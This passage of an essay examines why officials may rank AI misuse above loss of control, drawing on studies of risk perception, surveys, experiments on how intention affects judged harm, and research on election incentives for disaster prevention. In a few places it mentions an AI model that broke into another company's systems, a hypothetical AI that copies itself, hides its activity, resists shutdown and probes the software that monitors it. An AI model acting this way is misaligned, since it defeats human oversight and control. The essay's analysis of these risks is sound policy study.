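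The comparison was uneven, so that result is weaker evidence against the theory than it looks. The workers read a description of generative AI as a tool that makes text, images and videos, with ChatGPT as an example, while most of the other items were crimes or malicious software. For every hazard, people who dreaded it more also tended to think it riskier, whereas unfamiliarity was only weakly linked to perceived risk. The survey shows that a technology can seem strange without seeming especially dangerous, but it didn't cover loss of control.

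### What the public thinks about losing control

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) did ask about it in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*. They surveyed 1,100 people in Germany and 119 academic AI experts, mostly German, about 71 things that AI might do within ten years. Each person rated 15 of these, chosen at random. The averages below are on a scale from −100 to +100, where a positive number means people leaned towards "will happen" or "high risk".

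| Within ten years, AI… | Likelihood: public | Likelihood: experts | Risk: public | Risk: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | 68 | 91 | 68 | 78 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 18 | −24 | 57 | 44 |
| destroys humanity | −20 | −76 | 42 | 31 |
| supervises our private life | 56 | 61 | 67 | 65 |
| Average of all 71 | 13 | 25 | 35 | 19 |

The public thought loss of control was somewhat more likely than not and rated its risk far above average, so the psychometric prediction roughly holds. People rated criminal misuse higher still, by 11 points for risk and 50 for likelihood. The difference is therefore mostly about likelihood, and the public had a good reason to rank misuse as more likely, since criminals already misuse AI.

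The experts were less worried than the public about losing control of AI and more worried about criminals using it. An official who listened to these experts would have more reason to prioritize misuse than one who listened to voters.

American voters have similar views. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 400 registered voters and 120 AI researchers about 18 large-scale risks. Both groups thought existential risks, such as the collapse of civilization, were less likely than economic or ethical harms but more damaging if they happened. Voters rated AI risks overall as more likely and more damaging than the researchers did. They were also keener to slow AI development, as Slovic's link between dread and regulation would predict.

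Compared with the researchers, voters were particularly worried about misuse, such as terrorists using AI weapons. Gruetzemacher and colleagues leave open whether voters were overreacting to an emotive subject or researchers were playing down dangers they might be helping to create. The researchers who took part may also be unusual, since the survey team emailed 8,000 researchers and only 120 took part.

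Neither survey found that the public ignores loss of control. If officials do neglect it, either they judge the danger differently from voters, or something stops the public's dread from becoming pressure for action. There are three commonly proposed explanations for the second possibility.

### Do the benefits of AI make it seem safer?

People often judge a thing's risks and benefits by their general feeling about it, a shortcut psychologists call the affect heuristic. The more they like a technology, the more useful and less dangerous they tend to think it is. In reality, risk and benefit often go together, because people rarely put up with a dangerous technology that does nothing for them.

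Melissa Finucane, Slovic and colleagues tested the idea in experiments published in 2000. In one, they told people about only the risks or only the benefits of a technology such as nuclear power. People who read that its benefits were high tended to think its risks were lower, although they had learned nothing about its safety. In another, people's judgments of risk and benefit were more strongly opposed when they had to answer quickly, as one would expect if they were relying on a feeling. Emir Efendić and colleagues later repeated the first experiment and again found that judgments of risk and benefit moved in opposite directions.

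Gregory and Mendelsohn found the same opposition in the older ratings. The more personal pleasure people thought a hazard gave, the less they dreaded it and the less risky they thought it was. Economic benefits had a similar but smaller effect. Personal pleasure reduced perceived risk more for technologies than for other products and activities. They suggest that people asked about risk report something closer to harm minus benefit. If so, someone who gives a low rating may understand the danger perfectly well but think the benefits are worth it.

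Similar evidence exists for AI, though it is weaker than an experiment. In Brauner and colleagues' survey, people in the general public who thought AI riskier also thought it less useful, with a correlation of −0.64. Among experts, the correlation was −0.30. Gabbiadini (2024) also found a negative relationship between how valuable people thought AI was to society and how risky they thought it was. Neither result shows that learning about benefits makes people less afraid. People may differ in how they feel about technology in general, or those who fear AI may avoid it and so never learn what it is good for.

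The affect heuristic could explain why a government that expects AI to bring growth worries less about AI as a whole. It explains less well why that government would worry about misuse but not loss of control, because good feelings about AI should make both risks seem smaller. In the German survey, the public saw about as little benefit in AI that humans can't control (−24) as in AI misused by criminals (−27), so neither scenario seemed beneficial enough to lower its perceived risk.

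A supporter could answer that AI's benefits are tied more closely to loss of control than to misuse. Companies want agents that work for days without supervision, but that independence also makes it harder to notice when an agent goes wrong. An official who likes the idea of such agents might therefore see loss of control as a remote side effect of something good, and misuse as a crime unrelated to AI's benefits. This is a reasonable guess, but the surveys do not test it.

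### Do very large losses leave people numb?

Slovic has also studied how people become numb to large numbers of victims, which Wiener considers one cause of the neglect of rare catastrophes. In a 1997 study by David Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, people thought it less worthwhile to save 4,500 lives in a refugee camp of 250,000 than in a camp of 11,000, where those lives were a larger share of the total.

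A little arithmetic shows how numbing could change priorities. Suppose that concern grows with the square root of the number of deaths, a rule chosen only for illustration. Compare an AI-assisted attack that kills 1 million people with a loss of control that kills all 8 billion. The second kills 8,000 times as many, but causes only about 89 times as much concern:

√8,000 ≈ 89

Suppose an official thinks the attack is 100 times as likely as extinction. Extinction still matters 80 times as much as the attack when measured by expected deaths (8,000/100), but slightly less when measured by felt concern (89/100). The official therefore puts the attack first, despite making no mistake about how likely either event is.

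Numbing can explain why officials neglect loss of control more than misuse only if people imagine loss of control as far deadlier. Numbing would equally dull concern about misuse that killed half of humanity, such as the release of an engineered virus, and loss of control could also mean a local disaster with a few hundred victims.

Extinction differs from other disasters in more than the number of deaths, because nobody is left to recover. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber studied whether people see it that way. They asked participants to compare three outcomes adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people and one that kills everyone. Nearly all participants ranked them in that order, from best to worst. They then said which step was worse, from no catastrophe to 80% dead or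 from 80% dead to extinction.

Only about a quarter chose the second step, although most people in the research thought humanity should try to prevent its own extinction. More than 40% chose it when the victims were zebras. More people also chose it when the catastrophe sterilized its victims instead of killing them, or when the researchers reminded them of the long-term consequences. Schubert and colleagues concluded that people usually focus on the immediate deaths and suffering and think little about the future that would be lost.

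Choosing the first step is not necessarily a bias. It contains four times as many deaths as the second, and someone can reasonably hold that the suffering of living people matters more than the loss of people who would never exist. Someone who thinks this way will not rank extinction by AI far above a terrible pandemic, but would have no reason to dismiss it either. The finding therefore explains why extinction by AI might get no special priority, but not why officials would neglect it.

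None of this research was about AI, but one result in Brauner and colleagues' table looks like numbing. The public gave "destroys humanity" a risk rating of 42, well below the 67 for AI that supervises people's private lives. But people also thought extinction much less likely than such supervision, and the question was about risk to themselves personally. On average, they also rated AI that makes valuable works of art as less useful than AI that destroys humanity, which may mean they were answering rather quickly.

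### Does wide worry rank low?

People can sincerely worry about a danger and still care more about other things. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of Americans in May 2023, 61% agreed that AI could threaten civilization. But a poll that asks only about AI can't show whether people would give up lower taxes or shorter hospital waits to make it safer. In Gallup polls up to 2025 that asked Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words, few mentioned AI. Most named the government, immigration or the economy.

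People also have other worries about AI besides loss of control. Brauner and colleagues cite a 2023 American survey by Jamie Elsey and David Moss, who found that existential risk was not a main concern for most people. They worried more about concrete problems such as losing jobs, though many supported regulation.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested this kind of competition in three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* reports that headlines about catastrophe made people more afraid of it, but they were still much more worried about present problems. The warnings did not reduce concern about those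 problems, so people seem able to worry about both.

This suggestion has the best evidence about AI itself of the three, including experiments, though that evidence is about worry, not votes. It also fits what the other surveys found. Voters can dread loss of control, tell a researcher that they want AI to slow down and then choose a candidate for other reasons. More than half of the voters in Gruetzemacher and colleagues' survey wanted international bodies to manage AI risks, ahead of companies or national governments. This preference may further weaken the pressure on any one politician.

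The polls and surveys mostly predate the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face. If Slovic was right about signals, that incident could have moved loss of control up voters' lists even though it killed nobody. A useful poll would ask the same people every few months to rank loss of control, misuse of AI and the cost of living. Without such a poll, the low priority voters give AI could explain why politicians might do little about AI in general, but it is a less convincing explanation of why they would do more about misuse than about loss of control. For that, voters would have to rank misuse higher if they had to choose. The German and American ratings suggest that they might, but people in those surveys never had to choose.

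## Do dangers without an attacker get a weaker response?

If people react more strongly to attackers than to accidents, officials could prioritize AI misuse over loss of control even if they dreaded both equally and thought them equally likely.

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert made a well-known version of this argument in a newspaper column about climate change, reprinted in Random House's *It's The End Of The World As We Know It And I Feel Fine* (2006). Gilbert argued that the human brain evolved to respond to threats that are intended, immoral, immediate and sudden. Terrorism has all four features, but global warming has none, because nobody intends it, it breaks no moral taboo, most of its damage comes later and it worsens slowly. In one of Gilbert's examples, people worried more about anthrax, which killed almost no one in a year, than about influenza, which killed between 250,000 and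 500,000.

The column offers no experiments. Most people have had flu and recovered, while inhaled anthrax is unfamiliar and often fatal, so the research on dread could explain the stronger response to anthrax whether or not there was an attacker. Nuclear power is a counterexample, because people have long dreaded reactor accidents that nobody intends.

Sunstein (2007), in *On the Divergent American Reactions to Terrorism and Climate Change*, gave a broader explanation of the same contrast. The Iraq War had cost the United States more than the country expected to pay under the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to cut greenhouse gas emissions. Sunstein argued that Americans expected action against terrorism to help them soon at an acceptable cost, but expected little benefit in the near future from action on climate change. Outrage influenced those beliefs, but so did vivid memories, shortsightedness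 and a tendency to ignore how unlikely a frightening outcome is, so the comparison can't show how much the attacker matters. Sunstein also thought that Americans would support major climate action if it seemed cheap enough, or if an incident convinced them that they would benefit soon, and neither condition requires an attacker.

A biological attack planned with AI would be sudden, plainly immoral and carried out by a human attacker. Loss of control is harder to classify. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. If an AI system escaped human control and shut down a power grid within hours, the event would differ from a terrorist attack mainly in having no human attacker. If institutions instead gradually handed over their decisions to AI, the danger would have none of Gilbert's four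 features, so Gilbert's argument predicts that it would be neglected the most.

### When only the intention changes

Experiments can keep the harm the same and change only whether someone intended it. In a review, Cushman (2015) calls people's tendency to judge intended harm as worse than accidental harm one of the most reliable findings in moral psychology. For government priorities, it matters more whether people also think intended harm does more damage, because an official who overestimated the damage from attacks would make mistakes even in a careful cost-benefit analysis.

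The psychologists Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske tested this in 2013. In one experiment, 80 people read about a chief executive whose bad investment cost employees part of their pay. Some read that the investment was a mistake, others that the executive lost the money on purpose to make employees work harder. The employees suffered equally in both versions, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Budgets and Biases*. But people rated the harm as 39% greater when the executive had intended it, according to Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment*.

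In another experiment, 55 people read about a river that dried up, ruining farmers' crops. Some read that there had been too little rain, and others that a landowner had diverted the water to hurt the farmers. All of them then saw seven costs in quick succession, such as $80 for medical supplies, and estimated the total. The correct answer was $2,862. People who had read about the lack of rain estimated $2,753 on average, 4% too low, while those who had read about the landowner estimated $5,120, 79% too high.

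The error persisted when Ames and Fiske paid people to be accurate. The Association for Psychological Science's *Intent to Harm* reports that it also persisted when people could enter a separate sum to punish the landowner, so they were not simply adding a fine to their estimate of the harm. Ames and Fiske suggested that policymakers may spend too much on preventing murder and terrorism partly because intention makes those harms look bigger. But the experiments were small, and no participant had to divide up a budget.

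*Making the Bad Seem Worse* (2013), a Thinking Slowly blog post about the research, points out that participants exaggerated the intended harm but did not underestimate the unintended one. If officials do the same, they will overestimate the danger of misuse and judge the danger of loss of control about right. Efforts to prevent loss of control would then suffer only if misuse took money or attention away from them.

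Other studies suggest that people may play down accidents too. *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases* compared judges, attorneys and people without legal training, who rated harms from 1 to 9. The intended and accidental harms covered the same range of severity, but all three groups rated the intended ones higher, and intention accounted for about half of the variation. Judges and attorneys rated accidental harms lower than the untrained group did, though the groups agreed about intended harms. Lawyers often decide whether to excuse accidents, and this habit may affect how serious they think the damage is.

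Good intentions can also make harm look smaller. *The Aversive Racism Theory of Cultural Appropriation* reports an experiment in which people rated the harm of cultural appropriation at 4.49 on average when they read that someone had bad intentions, 2.99 when they read nothing about intentions, and 2.32 when the intentions were good. AI developers generally say they want their systems to benefit people, so the same effect could make an accident with their systems seem less harmful than it was.

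Ames and Fiske think people exaggerate intended harm because they want to blame someone and are building a case. In later experiments, *Perceived intent motivates people to magnify observed harms* (2015), they found that people were keener to spend time on blaming and punishing when someone had intended the harm. Blame is probably not the whole explanation, though. Gonzalez, Jung and Critcher, in *Responsibility Amplifies Empathic Forecasts*, found that people expected a video to affect others more if they chose it themselves than if a computer picked it at random. This was true of pleasant videos as well as unpleasant ones, and a wish to blame someone wouldn't explain the effect for pleasant videos.

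Intention has a large effect on how much punishment people want. In *When empathy leads to aggression*, people supported more punishment for deliberately damaging an object (37.1 on average) than for accidentally harming a person (21.4). Support was highest for deliberately harming a person (54.5). But people can want prevention without wanting punishment. After a train crash, for example, they may demand better signals without wanting to send the driver to prison.

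### Intention, human causes and failures to act

The two versions of the river experiment differed in both intention and cause, since a person caused one shortage and the weather caused the other. The experiment with the chief executive isolated intention better, because a person caused the loss in both versions. Discussions of risk often merge these two differences with a third, between doing harm and failing to prevent it. The table separates all three.

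| Event | Did a person intend the harm? | Did people create the danger? | Act or omission? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A landowner diverts a river to ruin crops | Yes | Yes | Act |
| An executive makes an honest mistake | No | Yes | Act |
| A river dries up for lack of rain | No | No | Neither |
| A terrorist uses AI to make a virus | Yes | Yes | Act |
| An AI system escapes because its developer left weak controls in place | No | Yes | Mostly omission |

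Across four experiments in *Human and Nature‐Caused Hazards*, Siegrist and Sütterlin (2014) found that people judged the same outcome, such as a number of dead birds, more negatively when humans had caused it than when nature had. The feelings the situation aroused fully accounted for the difference. People also judged nuclear power more harshly than solar power after reading identical information about their risks.

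Officials who react more strongly to human-made dangers should worry more about both AI misuse and loss of control than about a natural pandemic. People build AI systems, so a runaway system is as much a human creation as a virus designed with AI. This bias would therefore not lead officials to neglect loss of control in favor of misuse.

The contrast between acts and omissions is more relevant to the charge of neglect. In a 1990 study by the psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron, many people said they would not give a child a vaccine that could itself kill, even if it would kill fewer children than the disease. In a 2002 study, which Ziano, Wang and colleagues repeated in *Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm*, people also thought it more moral to cause harm as a side effect than to cause it directly.

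A company that loses control of an AI system has usually done something more forgivable than a terrorist who releases a virus. The terrorist does harm directly, while the company has built a useful product and failed to contain it. Officials may judge their own choices in a similar way. Allowing a dangerous system may feel to them like doing nothing, whereas banning a useful one is an act that people can resent.

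### Does moral judgment add to dread?

The Covid-19 pandemic suggests that governments can respond strongly to a danger without an attacker. In 2020 they closed schools and borders to slow a virus that few people thought anyone had released on purpose.

In April 2020, Bostrom, Böhm and colleagues surveyed 3,203 American internet users for *Credible Threat* (2020). Roughly half answered questions about the coronavirus and the rest about climate change. In each group, 400 people also said which of six kinds of publicly funded research they supported, three for each danger. Bostrom and colleagues then estimated how strongly different attitudes predicted the number of research policies people supported for the danger they were asked about, holding the other attitudes, political views, age and gender constant. In this table, higher numbers mean a stronger link, and a range that includes zero means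 there may be no link.

| Attitude | Coronavirus (95% range) | Climate change (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Threat and dread | 0.20 (0.10 to 0.31) | 0.23 (0.08 to 0.37) |
| Moral concern and responsibility | 0.00 (−0.10 to 0.11) | 0.13 (−0.03 to 0.30) |

Moral judgment added nothing detectable to dread for the coronavirus and perhaps a little for climate change. Dread and moral judgment are hard to separate, however, because people who felt threatened also tended to have moral concerns. The survey is a weak test of whether outrage at a villain makes people want more action, because it asked about moral concerns in general, not about blame, and neither danger had an attacker.

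The survey does show that people can strongly support action against a danger nobody intended. On average, respondents supported 1.58 of the three pandemic policies and 0.80 of the three climate policies. Vaccine research was the only policy with majority support in both halves of the survey. The virus was spreading suddenly and killing people at the time, so the other features Gilbert describes may matter more than intention. An AI system visibly doing damage might also get a strong response without a human attacker. The lack of an attacker would matter more beforehand, while officials were still deciding whether to prepare.

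### Who would people blame for a loss of control?

A runaway AI system would have a developer, unlike the drought in the river experiment, which nobody caused. *Partisan Animosity as Blame* explains that people may blame someone for harm they didn't foresee if it seems they should have foreseen it. AI developers who have published warnings about loss of control would struggle to claim that nobody could have known.

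People may even regard such harm as intentional. *Mental states* (Kupfer et al., 2026) describes a pair of 2003 studies by the philosopher Joshua Knobe. In the best-known story, a company chairman learns that a profitable project will also harm the environment, says he doesn't care about the harm, and approves the project. Most people said he harmed the environment intentionally. When the project would help the environment instead, most said he did not help it intentionally. A developer who knowingly released an unsafe system might resemble the chairman, although most developers say they care about safety and none can be certain that a disaster will follow.

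Blame also depends on the outcome. Kupfer et al. cite experiments in which people blamed the same reckless act more when it did severe harm. This was partly because they assumed the person had been more careless, but they still wanted harsher penalties after the researchers controlled for this. An AI company that narrowly avoids a catastrophe may therefore face much less anger than one that causes it, even if both took the same risks. For an unprecedented danger, that anger would come too late to help prevent the first disaster.

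Gray, Young and Waytz (2012) argue that people understand wrongdoing as an intentional agent making a victim suffer. A future loss of control has no obvious wrongdoer or identifiable victim. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face came closer to this pattern because an AI model broke into another company's systems, but people feel less sympathy for a hacked company than for an injured child.

People could treat the model itself as the wrongdoer, because they easily see intentions in things that have none. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film of two moving triangles and a circle. All but one described the shapes as living beings, usually people. An AI system that copied itself, hid its activity and resisted a shutdown would be much easier to see as a villain than those shapes were. US senators named a 2026 hearing "Rogue AI", and "rogue" suits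 an attacker better than a faulty machine. If officials see such systems as attackers, then by Gilbert's argument they should respond strongly to loss of control.

Experiments on more ordinary machines suggest that people often judge them less harshly than they judge humans. Yochanan Bigman and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (2023), found that people were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, largely because they thought the algorithm was less motivated by prejudice. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) asked about crashes in cars that a human and a machine drove together, and found that people blamed the machine less than the human when both made a mistake.

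César Hidalgo and colleagues found a more complicated pattern in *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), which compared people's reactions to the same events when a person or a machine was responsible. People tended to judge humans by their intentions and machines by the results. If so, an AI accident that killed many people could cause great anger, while a harmless escape by an AI might cause little. But the experiments involved machines such as hiring software and cars, which do not try to avoid being switched off, so they don't show how people would judge a system that did.

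### Good reasons to treat attackers differently

Unbiased governments may still do more about attacks than about accidents, because attackers respond to what governments do. Suppose a town has a 10% chance each year of a flood and a separate 10% chance of a terrorist attack, and either would do $100 million of damage. Each danger has an expected cost of $10 million a year. The town can halve the damage from either one by spending $6 million a year on protection.

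Flood protection would save $5 million a year, so it isn't worth the price. If protection against terrorists also led half of them to give up, the expected cost of attacks would fall to 5% of $50 million, or $2.5 million. The town would save $7.5 million, so it should buy that protection. The town would be right to treat the two dangers differently, even though they are equally likely and equally damaging.

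Attackers can also switch targets. If the terrorists who avoided the town attacked an unprotected neighbor instead, the neighbor's expected damage would rise by $5 million. The country would then save only $2.5 million, less than the cost of protection. The strategic argument therefore supports defenses that deter attackers or protect many targets, but not everything a government might do after an attack.

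The same reasoning applies to AI misuse. Prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, a priority under the June 2026 executive order, may deter criminals, but deterrence doesn't work on a faulty system. If one AI model blocks dangerous requests, criminals may switch to another. Governments may also have more tools against misuse than against unintended harm. Chin lists six kinds of measures for intended harm, including checking customers' identities and disrupting malicious use, but only two for unintended harm: stronger accountability and investigation of failures. The gap is smaller than it looks, because Chin lists other measures, such as making AI agents easier to monitor, under different headings.

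The strategic argument for a weaker response to dangers without an attacker applies less to loss of control of AI than to floods. Governments can't deter a flood, but they can use fines to deter the carelessness at AI companies that leads to accidents. An AI system that pursues a goal may also adapt to defenses, for example by looking for gaps in the software that monitors it. If officials give terrorists extra attention because they adapt, they should also take such a system more seriously than an ordinary software fault.

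Security specialists often use "threat modeling", which Chin avoids as a general term because it implies a threat actor, and some AI risks have no clear one. Officials who follow the habits of security work and start by asking who the enemy is could overlook a danger from a system their agency bought and trusts.

The river experiment provides some evidence of bias, because adding up past losses doesn't require deterring or outwitting the next attacker. To find out whether the bias affects budgets, researchers could ask officials to divide money between dangers with the same likelihood, damage and cost of prevention. Some officials would read about an accident, others about attackers who were still free, and a third group about a lone attacker who hid bombs and then died, leaving nobody to deter or outwit. Officials who reasoned strategically would spend as much on the dead attacker's bombs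 as on an accident, while biased officials would spend more on the bombs.

In a similar experiment, researchers could describe the same AI escape either as a software fault or as a deliberate attempt to evade its developers. They would need to specify in both versions whether the system could adapt to new defenses. Officials who based their spending on that ability would be thinking strategically, while those who based it on whether the system seemed malicious would be showing bias.

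Real budgets are harder to interpret. Spending on biological defense after the 2001 anthrax letters could reflect outrage, a reasonable fear of another attack, or both. A strategic government would favor defenses that work against many kinds of attack and cut them back if its enemies became weaker, while one driven by outrage would be more likely to keep guarding against the last attacker's method.

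## How do elections and short terms of office affect prevention?

An official who judges a danger accurately may still do little about it. An official's political time horizon, the period over which they expect reward or blame for a decision, is often much shorter than the period over which prevention brings benefits. Taxpayers notice the cost of a flood barrier at once, but the flood it stops may come 15 years later, when another mayor would get the credit.

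Besides the problem of timing, voters can't easily tell a disaster that officials averted from one that was never going to occur, because in both cases nothing happens.

### Why an official might refuse a good bargain

Suppose that a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, can happen only once and would cost 1,000. By spending 10 now, a government can permanently halve the yearly chance. The expected saving over 30 years is the fall in the chance that the disaster happens in that time, multiplied by its cost:

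1,000 × (0.995³⁰ − 0.99³⁰) ≈ 1,000 × (0.8604 − 0.7397) ≈ 121

Over a four-year term, the same sum gives about 20. Now suppose that voters credit the official with only a tenth of the saving.

| Period the official cares about | Expected saving | Official's gain with full credit | Official's gain with a tenth of the credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| 30 years | 121 | 121 | 12 |

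Prevention costs 10 and returns about 120 to society. An official who thinks only about the next four years but gets full credit should still pay for it, because the benefit to them is 20. An official who gets a tenth of the credit but cares about all 30 years should also pay, because the benefit is about 12. The official refuses only when a short horizon and low credit combine, which reduces the benefit to 2.

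The one-tenth share is invented, and the example leaves out interest and assumes that voters blame the official for the whole cost. Researchers can study how much credit voters really give.

### What American voters rewarded

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) combines results from the five presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 with records of federal spending and disaster damage in nearly all of America's 3,141 counties. It separates relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control. Each year, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

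They then estimated how the vote for the president's party changed with spending in the three years before an election. They compared each county with itself over time, so lasting differences between counties did not distort the results. They also adjusted for national swings, disaster damage and the party's previous vote share.

An increase in a county's disaster relief from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.8 percentage points in vote share for the president's party, or about one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes.

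Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded relief paid directly to individuals but not collective relief, such as money to clear debris. Only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, and the rest went on things that people share. Healy and Malhotra therefore could not tell whether some of voters' apparent indifference to prevention was really a preference for receiving a check.

To see what voters were giving up, they estimated how much preparedness reduced later damage. A 1% increase in preparedness over two four-year election cycles went with 0.105% less damage in the next cycle. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so the reduction was worth about $49.4 million. The extra preparedness cost about $6.7 million:

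$49.4 million ÷ $6.7 million ≈ $7.37 saved per dollar in one cycle

Protection lasts longer than one election cycle, but it wears out, and the money could have earned interest elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra assumed 6% wear and 4% interest a year, so the saving is worth about a third less each cycle, starting with the first, and the total is about $15 for each dollar spent.

The $15 figure is rough. The margin of error around the 0.105% alone allows anything from about $3 to $27. The figure is also an average over projects the government chose to fund, and the next project on the list would probably save less. On the other hand, it counts only damage to property and crops, not lives.

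Healy and Malhotra use "myopic" in their title to mean that voters don't reward spending before a disaster has happened. Several of the results are evidence against simple impatience. Voters ignored preparedness projects even when the government started and finished them within one presidential term, so confusion about which president deserved credit was probably not the main reason. Relief in the final year before an election won about as many votes as relief over three years.

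Voters may not have noticed the preparedness spending. It never exceeded $1.59 per person over three years, and in most cases a county received none.

### Do voters dislike prevention or fail to hear about it?

Evidence from France is consistent with the American results. Morvan and Paty (2023), in *Natural disasters and voter gratitude*, found that natural disasters reduced the chances of mayors who sought re-election between 2008 and 2020. Prevention plans reduced the effect of disasters on town budgets, but voters did not reward mayors for the plans.

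The main challenge comes from surveys in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024), which covered 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69% wanted the government to put prevention before relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. Most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government also chose prevention.

Participants also said how likely they were to re-elect an imaginary governor. Some versions of the governor had raised taxes and cut other programs to pay for prevention or relief, while others had refused. Spending on prevention raised support 3.3 times as much as spending on relief. The share who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and 1.5 for relief.

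Survey respondents don't have to pay for what an imaginary governor spends, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. Between 1990 and 2022, American states held 11 general-election referendums that legislatures had proposed solely to pay for disaster preparedness. Voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of all such referendums over a similar period. However, the sample is small, and some of the votes came soon after a disaster, when memories were fresh.

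The two sets of results are compatible if voters like prevention but rarely hear about it. Survey respondents knew exactly what the governor had done, and referendum voters see the spending on the ballot paper. Most preparedness spending gets no such publicity. WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021) describes research in which Michael Bechtel and Massimo Mannino also traced opposition to a lack of information about the advantages of preparedness, rather than to a lack of experience with disasters.

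Politicians may also misread voters. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, surveyed state legislators and the public and found that the public was as interested in preparedness as in relief. Legislators tend to think voters care more about relief. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* adds that legislators respond to what they think voters want, but are still more willing to spend on relief. An official who wrongly believes voters prefer relief has little reason to publicize prevention, so voters have little chance to reward it.

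Nicholas Short, one of the researchers behind the 2021 and 2023 surveys, thinks spending on prevention is unlikely to cause a backlash if it isn't wasteful, both parties support it and officials explain why it is needed (Georgia Tech, *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party*, 2026). All three conditions are harder to meet for AI, because specialists still disagree about which measures would prevent a loss of control.

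### Why sensible voters might punish prevention

Voters could discourage prevention even if they were rational and well informed about spending. Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, built a mathematical model in which voters know that politicians spend too little on prevention, re-elect them anyway, and would punish any who spent more.

In the model, voters don't know how likely a disaster is or whether a politician is corrupt. A corrupt politician can profit from prevention, for example by giving a friend the contract for a dam that nobody needs. Spending on prevention therefore makes voters suspicious.

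Some invented numbers show how quickly suspicion can grow. Of 100 politicians, suppose that 10 are corrupt and always spend on prevention. The other 90 are honest and spend only when it is worthwhile, which is a tenth of the time. Voters then see 10 corrupt politicians and 9 honest ones spending:

10/(10 + 9) ≈ 53%

Although only one politician in ten is corrupt, a politician who spends on prevention is more likely than not to be corrupt. Honest politicians who want to keep their jobs may therefore avoid spending on prevention even when the danger is real.

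Voters face a similar problem with AI. They can't check for themselves how likely a loss of control is, and they may suspect that an official who supports strict rules is protecting large AI companies from smaller rivals. They could also suspect the motives behind action against misuse, but less easily, because everyone can see that criminals exist.

Hartmann (2023), in *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*, tested part of this idea in southern Malawi, where floods come almost every year. People chose between imaginary candidates for parliament whose records on floods varied at random. They favored candidates who had worked on relief over those who had worked on preparedness. But when they learned that preparedness work had reduced flood damage, they valued it about as much as effective relief.

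People in the experiment seem to have doubted that preparedness would work. Hartmann found no sign that fear of corruption explained this doubt, which counts against that part of the model. Over six choices, participants who repeatedly saw preparedness succeed became more willing to reward it. People cannot see preparedness succeed against a danger that has never occurred.

### Impatience or distrust?

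To support prevention, voters also have to trust later governments to keep a promise. Jacobs and Matthews (2012), in *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?*, tested whether people reject long-term policies because they are impatient or because they doubt the benefits will arrive.

In 2008, Jacobs and Matthews showed Americans a plan to rescue Social Security, the national pension program, by raising taxes and cutting pensions a little now to avoid much larger tax rises and cuts later. Some people read that the crisis would otherwise come in five years, others that it would come in 40. Support was nearly 20% higher among those who read five years, according to the pair's 2013 paper, *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier*.

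The delay in the reform's benefits mattered only to people who had little trust in government. It mattered less to people who read that the reform was simple bookkeeping. Jacobs and Matthews found little evidence that people cared less about the future itself, or opposed the reform because they expected to die before it paid off.

The role of trust is less certain than the effect of delay. The researchers assigned the delay at random, but they could only measure trust, and trusting people may differ from others in other ways. Trust has not made the same difference in every later experiment. The effect of delay was also not very large. *Does Timing Matter?* (2008), an early version of the study based on 1,067 people, estimated this effect at about a tenth of the support scale, similar to the difference between people with and without a college degree.

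If distrust is the main obstacle, stronger warnings to voters about a distant danger won't help much. In follow-up studies, Jacobs and Matthews found that Americans were more willing to pay higher taxes for education or the environment when the law reserved the money for that purpose. They were also more willing to pay a fuel tax for infrastructure if their local government, rather than Congress, oversaw the project. A government could reserve money for testing advanced AI, though local control is hardly an option there.

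### When governments do accept costs now

Elected governments sometimes impose costs today for benefits decades away. In *Governing for the Long Term*, Jacobs (2011) asks when they do so by looking at pension reforms in the United States in 1977 and 1983, Britain in 1986, Canada in 1998, and Germany in 1989 and 2001. The Canadian reform raised pension contributions from about 6% of covered earnings to 9.9% by 2003 to build up a fund before the baby boomers retired.

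Jonathan Boston, a New Zealand policy scholar, summarized the argument in a lecture at American University. A government is more likely to invest in the future if it is fairly safe from defeat at the next election, expects large long-term returns, and has institutions that can handle opposition from those who would pay.

Preventing AI disasters only partly meets these conditions. Few Americans choose a candidate because of AI, so an official could probably spend more on testing advanced models without losing an election. But the returns are much harder to predict than those of a pension fund, where officials already know how many people will retire. The companies that would bear most of the cost of strict rules are also rich and well organized, and they follow policy far more closely than the average voter.

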